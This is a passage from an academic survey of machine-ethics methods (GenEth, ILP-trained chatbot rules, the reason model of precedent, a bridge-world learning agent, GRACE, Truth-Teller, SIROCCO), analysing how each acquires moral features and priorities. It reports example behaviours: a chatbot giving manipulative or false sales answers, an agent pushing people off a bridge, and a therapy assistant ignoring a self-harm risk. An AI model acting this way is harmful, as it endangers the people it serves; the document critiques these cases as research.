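In all six driving cases, features entered the list only because the ethicist mentioned them. GenEth can also reveal that a feature is missing. As with MedEthEx, no principle can fit two cases that have identical scores and opposite verdicts. Anderson and Anderson conclude that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ morally in a way the scores do not capture. Either one case has a feature that the other lacks, or both have the same feature to different degrees and the range of scores is too coarse to show the difference.

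The medication reminder system that Hooker and Kim criticised, which must decide whether to notify an overseer, shows both possibilities. Suppose GenEth already has the features of harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, all scored from −1 to 1, and none of the following patients is at risk of harm. Each number is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying.

| Patient | Verdict | Benefit and autonomy, as first scored | Benefit, autonomy and interaction, after the repairs |
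|---|---|---|---|
| Declines a pill that would make them slightly more comfortable | do not notify | 2, −2 | 2, −2, 0 |
| Declines a pill that would end debilitating symptoms | notify | 2, −2 | 4, −2, 0 |
| Gives no response when offered a pill with a small benefit | notify | 2, −2 | 2, −2, 2 |

The initial scores do not distinguish the three patients. When the ethicist enters the patient with debilitating symptoms, GenEth detects a contradiction with the first patient and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict or identify a difference between the cases. The ethicist decides that the second pill does far more good, and so widens the range of values for benefit. The silent patient produces another contradiction, which the ethicist resolves by adding a feature, interaction, and a duty to maximise it.

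GenEth can detect that a feature is missing, but a person has to identify it. The program works only with the scores, so it cannot discover that the patient's silence matters.

The ethicist could also resolve the contradiction by correcting a score. A patient who says nothing has not refused the pill, so there may be no decision to respect. If the ethicist scored both actions 0 on autonomy, the silent patient's case would no longer match the first patient's, and GenEth would not need the new feature.

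These repairs would produce different structures in a normative graph. One would make the feature of interaction a reason to notify. The other would treat the silence as an undercutter that cancels the reason not to notify. Both fit the three verdicts, but they give different results for a silent patient whose pill would do no good. The new reason would still require the system to notify the overseer, while the undercutter would leave no reason for or against notifying. GenEth's contradiction test shows that the structure is missing something, but not what type of consideration is missing.

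### Features that never cause a contradiction

An ethicist can also overlook a feature without causing a contradiction. Suppose the ethicist had forgotten the passenger in case 3 and scored both actions 0 on preventing harm. In case 5, the driver is far over the limit for no reason, so the two cases would then differ only in how much the driver is speeding. Taking control would score higher than the other action on the speed limit, by 2 in case 3 and by 4 in case 5. The verdicts are opposite, but because the scores are not identical, GenEth would detect no contradiction.

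GenEth could then fit all six cases with a clause under which the car takes control whenever doing so scores at least 3 higher on keeping to the speed limit than leaving the driver in control. This clause would attribute to the degree of speeding a difference that is really due to the emergency. If the ethicist kept forgetting about passengers, the car would take over from a driver racing to hospital at very high speed.

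The Andersons try to make such oversights less likely by having GenEth suggest what kind of case to enter next. It may suggest one with the same scores as an earlier case but the opposite verdict. This helps because an ethicist can come up with such a case only by thinking of something the scores leave out. But such a case may exist even if the ethicist can't think of one.

### Whether a feature counts for or against an action

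GenEth also has to determine whether to maximise or minimise each new feature, which is roughly the question of polarity. Anderson and Anderson give a rule for inferring this from the verdict. There is a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the preferred action or absent from the other, and a duty to minimise it if it is absent from the preferred action or present in the other.

The rule works only for features that favour the preferred action. Suppose the Andersons had entered case 2, the weaving driver, before case 1. The preferred action, taking control, doesn't respect the driver's autonomy, but the other action does, so GenEth would have to infer a duty to minimise respect for autonomy. The rule also gives conflicting answers when both actions have a feature. In case 1 both score 1 on preventing a collision, so GenEth would have to maximise that feature because the preferred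 action has it and minimise it because the other action has it too.

Anderson and Anderson repeated the rule unchanged in 2015. In practice the ethicist corrects its mistakes, because GenEth displays each inferred duty for confirmation. For the reminder system, the ethicist entered the case of the patient who declined a slightly more comfortable day. The preferred action, not notifying, lacked the benefit, so GenEth inferred a duty to minimise benefit. When the ethicist rejected this, GenEth changed it to a duty to maximise benefit. The preferred action then satisfied no duty better than the alternative did, so GenEth prompted the ethicist for a feature that would explain the verdict. The ethicist named respect for autonomy.

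That last check can also lead to new features, and it needs only one case. It would also catch many wrong directions that an ethicist confirmed by mistake. For example, if the ethicist confirmed a duty to minimise respect for autonomy, the preferred action in case 1 would be two points behind on that duty (a lead of −2) and level on the others. No principle could then fit the case, because clauses set only minimums. Any clause satisfied by a lead of −2 would also be satisfied by a lead of 2, so it would support the opposite verdict too.

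The ethicist supplies each feature's polarity, and GenEth checks whether it is consistent with the verdicts. GenEth also allows each feature only one polarity in a domain. Holists about reasons, who think a fact can count for an act in one context and against it in another, would consider this a mistake.

### How often ethicists agreed with GenEth

The Andersons evaluated GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's verdicts with those of ethicists. They gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, patients' refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 dilemmas, and a majority did on the other 11. Disagreement was greatest over refusals of treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx.

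These figures are less impressive than they look. About 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had learned from, and its principle fits those by design. One of the five ethicists was a member of the project and gave the same answers as GenEth every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Since each dilemma has two possible actions, guessing would match about half the answers.

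The test is also weak evidence about structure, because a system can reach the right verdicts with the wrong features. The Andersons think they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might well raise agreement, but it would direct the ethicists' attention to the features GenEth already has and make them less likely to notice one it lacks.

The method can use the public's judgments instead of ethicists'. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues propose describing conflicts of values in short vignettes, asking the public what to do, and using machine learning to extract principles from the answers.

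### GenEth's features and the parts of a normative graph

A feature in GenEth is most like a reason in a normative graph, and the duty attached to it supplies the polarity. The main difference is that GenEth has no separate types for modifiers and undercutters. In the cake example, an ethicist could account for your mother releasing you from your promise by scoring eating the cake at 0 instead of 1 on keeping promises. The niece's regret could similarly lower the score for the theft. This gives the right verdict, but readers can no longer tell from the scores why they are low, and whoever scores the next case has to remember to make the same adjustments.

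If the ethicist forgot to adjust for the release, a contradiction might expose the mistake. The ethicist might then add the release as a feature that counts in favour of giving the cake away. This could fit all the verdicts, but it would misdescribe the situation, because being released from a promise to eat a cake only removes a reason to eat it and doesn't add a reason to give it to someone else.

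Anderson and Anderson recognise that some facts, such as time and probability, affect the values of features. They call these facts meta-features and leave them to other parts of the system. For example, an early version of the reminder system ran on a small humanoid robot called Nao. An overseer entered the greatest harm that could result from missing a dose and the number of hours before it would occur, along with similar information about the benefit. The program then adjusted the scores as time passed. A normative graph would represent the passing of time as an amplifier of the harm, whereas the robot's designers wrote it into a formula themselves.

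GenEth's features come in degrees, which is one convenience the graph lacks. A reason in a graph is either present or absent and has one default weight. To treat reckless speeding as worse than mild speeding, the graph would need a second reason or an amplifier.

The Andersons' strongest objection to a system like the graph is that fixed weights cannot capture how duties relate. The antibiotic and chemotherapy cases from MedEthEx support this objection.

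The driving cases do not support it. Give preventing harm and staying in lane a weight of 2 each, and the other three duties a weight of 1. Multiplying each lead in the table by its weight and adding the results gives the preferred action these totals:

| Case | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear lane | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Weaving | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| 3. Hospital | 2 − 2 + 4 | 4 |
| 4. Hay bale | 1 − 2 + 8 | 7 |
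| 5. Far over the limit | −2 + 4 | 2 |
| 6. Person ahead | −2 + 4 | 2 |

The preferred action scores higher in every case, so five fixed weights reproduce all the verdicts that GenEth needed five clauses to produce. The weights also do better than GenEth's principle in the choice between a dented car and an injured person, where the principle ranks the two actions equally. With the weights, the action that protects the car scores 1 − 8 = −7, so the person takes priority.

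Even in the medical cases, the objection fails against a graph that has an amplifier for fully autonomous refusals. GenEth can represent interactions between duties as combinations of minimums, and the graph can also represent them, but only as considerations that somebody has to identify.

### Learning rules for a chatbot

Inductive logic programming can also learn from plain facts, without anyone scoring duties. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) applies it to a customer-service chatbot. Companies' codes of conduct require honesty, empathy and confidentiality, but these words give little guidance in a particular conversation. Experts could not write detailed rules for every situation, so Dyoub and colleagues want the chatbot to learn them from examples.

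A trainer enters a customer's question, the chatbot's answer, some facts about the answer, and a verdict on whether the answer is unethical. A learning program called ILED revises the rules as examples arrive. In the first example, the chatbot recommends a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marks the answer as unethical. ILED begins with the rule that every answer is unethical. The next example is an acceptable answer backed by evidence, and ILED narrows the rule to answers without evidence.

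The chatbot then tells a customer that they will become fat without the product. This answer exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer marks it unethical. A fourth answer exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. ILED now has a second rule, that any answer spreading a false belief is unethical.

Neither rule mentions emotions, although Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach the chatbot that it is wrong to manipulate customers through fear or rage. Suppose the trainer entered a truthful answer that frightened a customer into buying something, and marked it as unethical. It would have the same facts as the acceptable fourth answer, so the two verdicts would contradict each other. The trainer evidently needs to distinguish harmless appeals to emotion from manipulative ones. In GenEth, an ethicist could immediately add a feature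 for this. ILED can use only the conditions its designers declared in advance, which in this example are a lack of evidence, a false belief and the exploitation of emotions.

The chatbot's logic has an advantage over GenEth's flat list of features. Dyoub and colleagues write the rules in answer set programming, which lets a rule hold by default and have exceptions. A designer could write that you must eat the cake if you promised to, unless your mother has released you from the promise. The exception works like an undercutter, and its place in the rule shows which reason it cancels. None of the rules in the chatbot example contains such an exception. Before ILED could learn the one about the cake, someone would have to declare that being released from a promise might matter.

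## Learning reasons from rulings on individual cases

GenEth and the customer-service chatbot learn from unexplained verdicts. Common-law judges, by contrast, give a reason for each decision, and later judges must respect the reason as well as the outcome. Over the centuries this practice has produced large bodies of law that nobody planned as a whole.

In 2022 the philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty proposed in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* that machines could acquire moral information in the same way. In a talk of the same title, Canavotto (2023) describes the resulting information as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances. It grows one ruling at a time, and many people can add to it without first agreeing on a list of principles.

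### The reason model of precedent

Canavotto and Horty use the reason model of precedent, which Horty developed from work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. The model describes a dispute between two sides in terms of factors, which are fact patterns that each favour one side. A case is a triple $(X, P, s)$, where $X$ is the set of factors present, $s$ is the side that won, and $P$ is the reason the judge gave, which consists of some or all of the factors in $X$ that favour $s$.

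The ruling implies that the stated reason outweighs everything the losing side had. Let $X^-$ be the factors in $X$ that favour the losing side. For any set $U$ of factors on the losing side and any set $W$ on the winning side, the ruling ranks $W$ above $U$ if

$$U \subseteq X^- \quad\text{and}\quad P \subseteq W$$

The stated reason for a ruling outweighs the losing side's whole case, so it also outweighs any part of that case, and it still does when more factors favoring the same side are added. A new ruling is acceptable as long as the full collection of rulings, including the new one, never ranks each of two sets of factors above the other. Unlike systems that retrieve past cases, this model doesn't need to measure how similar two cases are.

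### A robot childminder

One of Canavotto and Horty's applications is a robot childminder. Suppose such a robot must decide whether a child may go out to play before dinner. The parents recognise four factors. Finished homework and a waiting friend favour going out, while darkness and a cough favour staying in. The parents have made two rulings.

| Ruling | Factors for going out | Factors for staying in | Outcome | Stated reason |
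|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, about Mia | homework, friend | darkness | go out | homework |
| Father, about Leo | homework | darkness, cough | stay in | cough |

The mother ranked finished homework above darkness in her ruling. The father may still keep Leo in because Leo has a cough and Mia did not, which lawyers call distinguishing a case. But he may not use darkness as his reason, even though the outcome would be the same, because ranking darkness above homework would contradict the mother's ruling.

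The next evening, it is getting dark, Mia has done her homework, and no friend is waiting. The robot has to let her out because the mother gave only the homework as her reason. If she had given the homework and the friend together, her ruling would not settle this case. The two rulings do not settle whether a child with a cough and unfinished homework may go out to a waiting friend, so the robot would have to ask. The four factors allow nine situations with reasons both for and against going out, and the two rulings settle four of them.

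In a normative graph, the rulings would constrain the weights so that the homework outweighs the darkness and the cough outweighs the homework. The rulings add only these priorities, which are useful, but the parents had already supplied the structure by specifying the two options, the four factors and the side that each factor favours.

### Intermediate factors

A flat list of factors has the same problem as GenEth's flat list of features. Suppose Mia's older sister offers to go out with her after dark. This answers the worry about the dark, but it isn't itself a reason to go out, and on a bright afternoon it would make no difference. In the basic model, a factor can only favour one side or the other, so the parents would have to enter the sister's company as a factor in favour of going out.

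In later work, Canavotto and Horty add intermediate factors, which lie between the plain facts and the issue in dispute. "It is unsafe outside" could be an intermediate factor. Darkness counts towards it and the sister's company counts against it, and only the intermediate factor bears on whether Mia may go out. The parents can rule on whether it is unsafe, just as they rule on whether she may go. Their ruling on safety then carries over to other issues, such as whether she may cycle to a friend's house.

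This partly captures the undercutters of a normative graph. If the parents rule that the sister's company makes it safe, the darkness no longer counts against going out. However, the sister's company can't merely weaken the worry, because an intermediate factor either holds or does not. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which facts bear on which intermediate factors, which is much of what a designer of a normative graph would hope to learn from the rulings.

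### An agent that learns from objections

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning agents. They credit Canavotto and Horty's paper as the inspiration for their learning step. Their agent has a reason theory, which is a set of default rules and a ranking of those rules. A default rule $X \rightarrow \varphi$ makes a type of action $\varphi$ obligatory when the fact $X$ holds, unless a higher-ranked rule defeats it. The logic comes from Horty's earlier work on reasons.

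The agent lives in a simulated world with two shores and a narrow bridge. Its task is to carry a parcel across. People sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out, and the agent knocks people off the bridge if it walks into them. The agent starts with no moral rules and repeats the following loop:

1. It reads the morally relevant facts of its situation, such as "someone is drowning", which the simulation supplies as labels.
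2. It finds the rules that these facts trigger and checks whether a single next move could satisfy them all.
3. If no move could, it follows the higher-ranked rule. If the ranking does not settle the conflict, it chooses at random.
4. It acts.
5. If a moral judge objects, the judge names the type of action that was obligatory and the fact that made it so. The agent adds this as a rule, unless it already has it, and ranks it above every rule it has just followed.

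At first the agent delivers its parcel while someone drowns. The judge objects that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning, and the agent adds the rule "drowning → rescue". After a similar objection it adds "person on the bridge → wait". Later, someone on the bridge blocks its way to someone drowning, so both rules apply. The agent has not ranked them, so it picks one at random and waits. The judge repeats that it should have rescued the drowning person. The agent already has that rule, so it learns only that rescuing ranks above waiting.

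These objections can add reasons as well as priorities, unlike the parents' rulings about the childminder. An objection supplies the fact, the action it supports and the polarity, which are three of the things a normative graph requires. Baum and colleagues also think people will find objections easy to give, since we often tell someone what they should have done and why.

### The bridge-world experiments

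Baum and colleagues reported no experiments, but Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested such an agent. The main test used a seven-by-seven grid. One person crosses the bridge, and another walks along the far shore and always falls into the water at the same spot. Anyone in the water drowns after 15 time steps. The judge was a program containing both the rule to rescue people and the rule not to push anyone off the bridge, with rescue ranked higher.

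Dargasz first trained separate neural networks to deliver the parcel, to rescue people and to predict collisions. The agent then received feedback for 100 episodes and learned both rules and their ranking. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, which adds up rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing, and weights the moral rewards heavily enough that they always take priority. Dargasz then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes.

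| | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent made fewer rescues than the reward-trained agent, but it left nobody in the water. It often delivered its parcel, which ended the episode, before the person on the shore fell in. The reward-trained agent had learned where the fall would happen and went there to wait.

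The 44 pushes are more troubling. They match the 44 episodes in which the two duties conflicted, so the agent was following its ranking each time, but they were unnecessary. The agent could have waited one step for the bridge to clear and still reached the swimmer in time, as the reward-trained agent did. A push may not even have saved time, since the rescue network steers the agent toward the nearest person in the water, who may well be the one it just pushed in.

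Dargasz replies that rescuing first was a sound priority for a judge who did not know how long a person could stay afloat. On this view, the reward-trained agent had only learned the timing of one simulation, which could mislead it elsewhere. Dargasz also tested the reason-based agent in worlds with random events, starting every episode in the dilemma. With a 10% risk of drowning at each step and a 50% risk that a collision would push someone in, it made 761 rescues and 456 pushes in 1,000 episodes. When the risk of drowning rose to 30%, it still put rescue first but made only 413 rescues, with 450 pushes. Dargasz counts keeping the same priority as an advantage, but concedes that such a large change in the odds might be a good reason to change it.

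The reply is right about the timing, but the pushes resulted from the wording of an obligation, which whoever programmed the judge had chosen before the agent learned anything. The judge's rule required the agent to rescue people as quickly as possible, and any wait conflicts with that. A duty to rescue people before they drown would conflict with waiting only when time was short. Dargasz considers this alternative too and suggests teaching the agent both duties, with "before they drown" ranked above not pushing and "as quickly as possible" ranked below it. Reversing the original ranking would also have stopped the pushes, but the agent would then have waited even when waiting meant a death.

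The experiments provide limited evidence about acquiring structure. They show that the loop can copy two rules and one priority from a program that already contains them. Dargasz acknowledges that training the rescue and collision networks in advance assumed knowledge of the duties, which goes against the idea that the agent should discover them through feedback.

The judge and the agent also interpreted one duty differently. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent had learned only to avoid stepping onto an occupied square. The judge therefore objected even though the agent's rules matched its own. The agent ignored objections that named a duty it had already recognised. This was sensible here, but it meant that such feedback could not correct the agent's idea of what the duty required.

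### GRACE and the therapy assistant

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to almost any kind of AI agent, including language models. Its architecture, GRACE, keeps the reason theory in a separate moral module and replaces the judge with a moral adviser. The adviser could be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts or some combination of these. The rules contain variables, so one rule can cover many wishes or pieces of private information.

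The example is an imaginary therapy assistant called TherapAI. It starts with a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranked rule to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A depressed patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the privacy rule applies, and the assistant does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds a rule to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that had applied.

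The patient later sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. The duty to report now outranks privacy, but it has no ranking relative to the patient's wishes. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the risk or to respect the plea, and the part of the agent that pursues its ordinary goals chooses between them. In Jahn and colleagues' example, the assistant calls for help because that fits its goal of giving appropriate therapy. This is better than choosing at random, as the bridge-world agent does, but it leaves a life-or-death conflict to the part of the system that does no moral reasoning.

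GRACE handles misunderstandings better than the earlier agent. When the adviser objects, the moral module checks whether it had already required the action the adviser wanted. If it had, the problem is how the agent carried out the duty, so the module passes on the objection without changing its rules.

However, the ranking method is too crude, because it places a new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case, including those that did not conflict with it. Suppose the first message had also mentioned that the patient did not want to talk about their family. The assistant could respect that wish and still report the danger. But because the wish rule had applied, the module would rank reporting above all patients' wishes, and that ranking would decide how the assistant responds to the later plea not to intervene. Reporting may well be the right answer there, but the adviser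 would never have considered whether it outweighs the plea. The bridge-world agent has the same flaw. The reason model of precedent avoids it, because a wish to avoid a topic is not a factor for or against reporting. The simplest repair would be to rank the new rule above only the rules that conflict with it.

### Where the facts come from

All three proposals need a vocabulary of facts, but they differ in how much a ruling can add. For the childminder, the factors and the side each one favors are fixed in advance. In the bridge world, the judge can turn a fact into a reason, but only if the simulation already has a label for it. Without a label for drowning, the judge could not have cited drowning as a reason.

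In GRACE, the adviser can introduce a new kind of fact. TherapAI's original rules did not mention foreseeable harm, yet after one objection it has to recognise such harm in whatever patients write. A language model might be able to do this, but the example assumes that it can. Jahn and colleagues mention working prototypes for reinforcement learning and language models, and plan to study whether the system can take in advice from real human overseers.

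According to WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, Horty also leads a project called AXAIS with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. They want to automatically translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. If they succeed, written law could supply much of the vocabulary that judges now need in advance, but only in areas where somebody has written the norms down.

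### What an objection can express

An objection in the bridge world always consists of one fact and one type of action. The cake example shows why this is not enough. Suppose an agent has the rule "promised → eat" and eats the cake even though your mother has released you from the promise. A judge wants to teach it to give the cake to your niece instead.

If the judge cites your niece's hunger, the agent learns that hunger outranks the promise and will break the promise whenever she is hungry, even if your mother has not released you from it. If the judge cites the release, the agent learns that the release is a reason to give your niece the cake, even if she has just had dinner. The agent does not learn from either objection that the release cancels the promise.

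GRACE allows a rule to combine facts, so an adviser could teach the rule "hungry and released → give". That gives the right verdict here, but the agent still hasn't learned that the release cancels the promise. If the alternative were to save the cake for tomorrow, the agent would still count the promise as a reason against it, and the adviser would have to teach it about the release again.

A more general version of Horty's logic could help, because in it a rule's conclusion can be that one rule outranks another. The release could then lower the rank of the promise, much as an attenuator would lower its weight. Dargasz suggests using such rules so that whether rescue comes first depends on the likely consequences of waiting. But a judge who can only name a fact and an action can't teach these rules, so a person would have to write them in.

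The judge also has no way to remove a reason. Hooker and Kim thought that the Andersons' medication reminder system counted a violation of autonomy where there was none. If an agent had learned that reason, a judge who shared their view could only teach the agent a higher-ranking reason. The mistaken reason would remain and could affect later cases where the higher-ranking one was absent.

### When judges disagree

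Under the reason model, the parents can disagree and still produce consistent rulings, because each has to respect what the other has already decided. But this makes the outcome depend on the order of the rulings. If the father had ruled first and held that darkness outweighs homework, the mother could not have let Mia out because of her homework. In law, a decision can be appealed to a higher court or overruled later, and a household or a hospital would need some equivalent.

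The bridge-world agent has no such safeguard. If one judge objected when it waited and another objected when it pushed past, it would rank rescuing above waiting and also waiting above rescuing. If it still applied Horty's definitions, each rule would defeat the other whenever they conflicted, and neither would be binding. The agent would then be free to walk away with its parcel while the swimmer drowned. Baum and colleagues recognise that people may give inconsistent feedback, but leave the problem to future work. They proposed a programmed judge for the first version partly because it would always be consistent.

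Dargasz hopes eventually to replace the program with a person or a group, and discusses who these judges should be. One worry is that relying on public opinion would make the agent's morality depend on what is popular. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and drawing on research on voting and public deliberation to appoint the judges. Appointing them this way might give them legitimacy, but ethicists disagree too, so the agent would still need a way to handle contradictory rulings.

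### How many rulings it takes

With $m$ factors on one side and $n$ on the other, there are $(2^m - 1)(2^n - 1)$ situations in which both sides have something in their favour. Five factors on each side give 961. A single ruling that one factor outweighs all five on the other side would settle 496 of these, more than half. But a judge who gives such a short reason also decides hundreds of cases without having thought about them. A longer reason is safer but settles fewer cases, so the number of rulings needed depends heavily on how long the judges' reasons are.

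A theory made of default rules needs at least one objection for each rule the designers didn't supply at the start. It may also need a ranking for each pair of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs, although some rankings follow from others. Progress can be slow because the agent learns only from objections. When it resolves a conflict correctly by chance, the judge stays silent and the agent may choose wrongly next time. If two rules conflict, the agent faces the conflict twice on average before the judge corrects it. In Dargasz's main test, conflicts arose in only 44 of 1,000 episodes. The reason model makes better use of its judges because it records rulings that approve an action as well as rulings that condemn one.

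Learning from objections also requires the agent to do something wrong first. That is harmless in a simulation, but TherapAI learned to report danger only after ignoring a patient who was about to hurt themselves. Judges could reduce the risk by ruling on imagined cases before anyone used the system, though they would have to think of the cases themselves. Dargasz suggests giving the agent some initial reasons that many ethical theories support, and Jahn and colleagues accept that professional codes could supply some of the rules in advance. In practice, the rulings would then correct and extend a list experts had already written.

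## Judging relevance by resemblance to earlier cases

Past cases can constrain later decisions and also help people notice what matters in a new case. The reason model of precedent leaves out this second use, because it requires someone to list the factors before the first ruling. Casuistry, which resolves moral problems by comparing them with cases whose answers are clear, depends on this use. Casuists hold that nobody needs a general list of relevant considerations, because someone who knows enough cases can see what matters in a new one from how it resembles and differs from them.

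Any two cases resemble each other in countless ways, most of them irrelevant. Rissland (2006) quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1958 advice to try methods similar "in an appropriate sense" to those that worked before. Minsky added that each kind of problem has its own relevant kinds of similarity. A method that finds relevant facts by looking for resemblances therefore seems to require some notion of relevance from the start.

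### Casuistry as a procedure

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, set out a procedure that the medical ethicist Carson Strong had proposed in 1988:

1. Identify the principles and professional duties that bear on the situation.
2. Identify the options.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ.
4. For each option, find a real or imagined case in which that option would clearly be justified, and the principle that would justify it.
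5. Decide which of these clear cases the new one most resembles in the relevant respects.

Comparison with other cases also helps with step 3. Suppose someone drawing the graph for the cake example has overlooked your mother's release. A clear case to compare with eating the cake would be an ordinary promise that nobody has withdrawn. Comparing the two makes the release much easier to notice. GenEth exposes a missing feature only when two verdicts conflict, whereas this comparison works before anyone has reached a verdict on the new case.

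But in Strong's procedure, the casuist starts with principles and uses them to decide what kinds of difference to look for. The procedure extends a rough list of considerations and makes it more concrete, so it can't be used without one.

### Truth-Teller

McLaren and Ashley automated part of step 5. Their program, Truth-Teller, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It lists the reasons the dilemmas share, the reasons that are stronger in one, and the reasons that occur in only one. It leaves the decision to the reader.

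A person first enters each case as a network of people, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for them. The actions always include telling the truth and some way of not telling it, and there may be a third. For example, a son who knows of his father's affair could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell his mother. The program sorts the reasons into four categories from the philosopher Sissela Bok (fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm) and recognises about 80 kinds of relationship.

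In one comparison, a young lawyer called Victor wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, has discovered that the star player is three months too old. Truth-Teller works through four phases:

- **Alignment** matches the reasons. The client's right to know about Victor's inexperience and Terry's reason to enforce the rules both fall under fairness. Terry's reason to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.
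- **Qualification** labels each reason by how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic, whether a principle supports it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involves.
- **Marshalling** selects the similarities and differences worth presenting.
- **Interpretation** turns them into English.

One reason counts as stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of the other qualities and lower on none. Fairness is stronger in Victor's case because a client places more trust in a lawyer than opposing players place in a coach, and the two fairness reasons are otherwise equal. The program does not force every comparison. For example, it reports that Victor's dilemma is difficult to compare with that of a man whom a murderer asks for his next victim's address, because only one is a matter of life and death.

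This representation is close to a normative graph. It has options, reasons that favour them, and facts, such as a relationship of trust, that amplify those reasons. But people entered all of this beforehand, and the comparison reveals Terry's duty to set an example only because someone had already thought to include it. The comparison is still useful to someone drawing a graph of Victor's case, because it might prompt them to ask whether a trainee is watching him.

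Five ethicists gave 20 of the program's comparisons marks out of 10, as if college students had written them. The averages were 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. Two comparisons written by people averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, although the ethicists preferred two of the program's comparisons to one of these. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that the sample of human writing was far too small to compare the program with people properly. Strong was also one of the graders.

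Several graders objected that Truth-Teller never generates hypothetical variations of a case. This is a serious gap for acquiring structure, because these variations can bring up a consideration that no stored case contains, such as whether an experienced colleague is checking Victor's work.

### SIROCCO

Bruce McLaren's next system, SIROCCO, uses a much larger record of moral decisions, which comes from the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Since 1954 the board has explained how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. According to NSPE, the board has published more than 650 opinions.

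McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, starts from the gap between a code's abstract principles and the facts of a case. The exact conditions under which a principle applies are very hard to state, but when the board explains a decision, it often links a principle to specific facts. Over many opinions, these links form an extensional definition, which defines something by its instances, as when someone explains "mammal" by pointing to dogs, bats and whales.

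SIROCCO predicts which provisions of the code and which past cases are relevant to a new dilemma, but it gives no verdict. In a case from 1990, for example, tenants are suing their landlord over defects in their building. The landlord's lawyer hires an engineer, who finds structural faults that endanger the tenants but are not part of the lawsuit. The lawyer tells the engineer to keep the finding confidential, and the engineer complies.

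Before SIROCCO can use such a case, a person has to rewrite it in a restricted language as a chronological list of facts. Each fact uses an event type from a fixed vocabulary and names the people and things involved. The transcriber also marks the fact whose ethics is in question, here the engineer's silence. If the board has already decided the case, the transcriber adds the provisions and earlier cases the board cited and the facts it linked them to.

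SIROCCO then searches its stored cases in two stages. It first compares cases by the types of fact they contain, ignoring who did what, and keeps those that match best. This comparison is quick, but it might not distinguish a case in which an engineer hides a danger from a client from one in which the client hides it from the engineer. The second, slower stage can distinguish them because it tries to pair up the individual facts so that each person plays the same part throughout and the events occur in a compatible order.

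The program collects the provisions that the board applied to similar facts in the best-matching cases. For the 1990 case, it suggests provisions about public safety, faithful service to a client and confidentiality. It can also point to an earlier case in which the board let one provision override another.

McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version without the recorded links between principles and facts, and with a program that searched the full text of cases. SIROCCO predicted the relevant provisions and cases better than either. *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, an account of the system from 2000, had already reported evidence that the links help.

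The comparison with the reduced version is more informative about acquiring structure. Both versions drew on the same cases, so the improvement came from information about which facts had made a principle apply, beyond the general resemblance between cases. The comparison with full-text search is less informative now because text retrieval has improved greatly since 2003. Both tests also treat the board's citations as the correct answers, so a program would score lower for suggesting a relevant provision that the board had overlooked.

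SIROCCO's main contribution to a normative graph is to connect abstract duties to concrete facts. In MedEthEx and METHAD, the designers had to work out those connections themselves, whereas SIROCCO takes them from decisions that experts had already explained. It suggests candidates for the graph but doesn't give them weights or polarities. Someone still has to work out that the lawyer's instruction is a reason for the engineer to stay silent and that the danger to the tenants is a reason to speak.

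Resemblance to an earlier case also leaves open the type of relation between considerations. If safety overrode confidentiality in that case, the danger may have outweighed the duty of confidentiality or cancelled it. The difference would matter to an engineer who could warn the tenants either by quoting the confidential report or by telling them to call an inspector. If the duty still counts, it favours telling them to call an inspector.

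SIROCCO also relies on past cases. It can propose only provisions that appear in its records, and can find them only through facts its vocabulary can express.

### Guarini's neural networks

SIROCCO compares cases using principles that people wrote. The philosopher Marcello Guarini investigated whether a machine could work without such principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, had suggested that neural networks might show how we could learn right from wrong without moral rules. From 2006, Guarini trained small networks on cases of killing and allowing to die.

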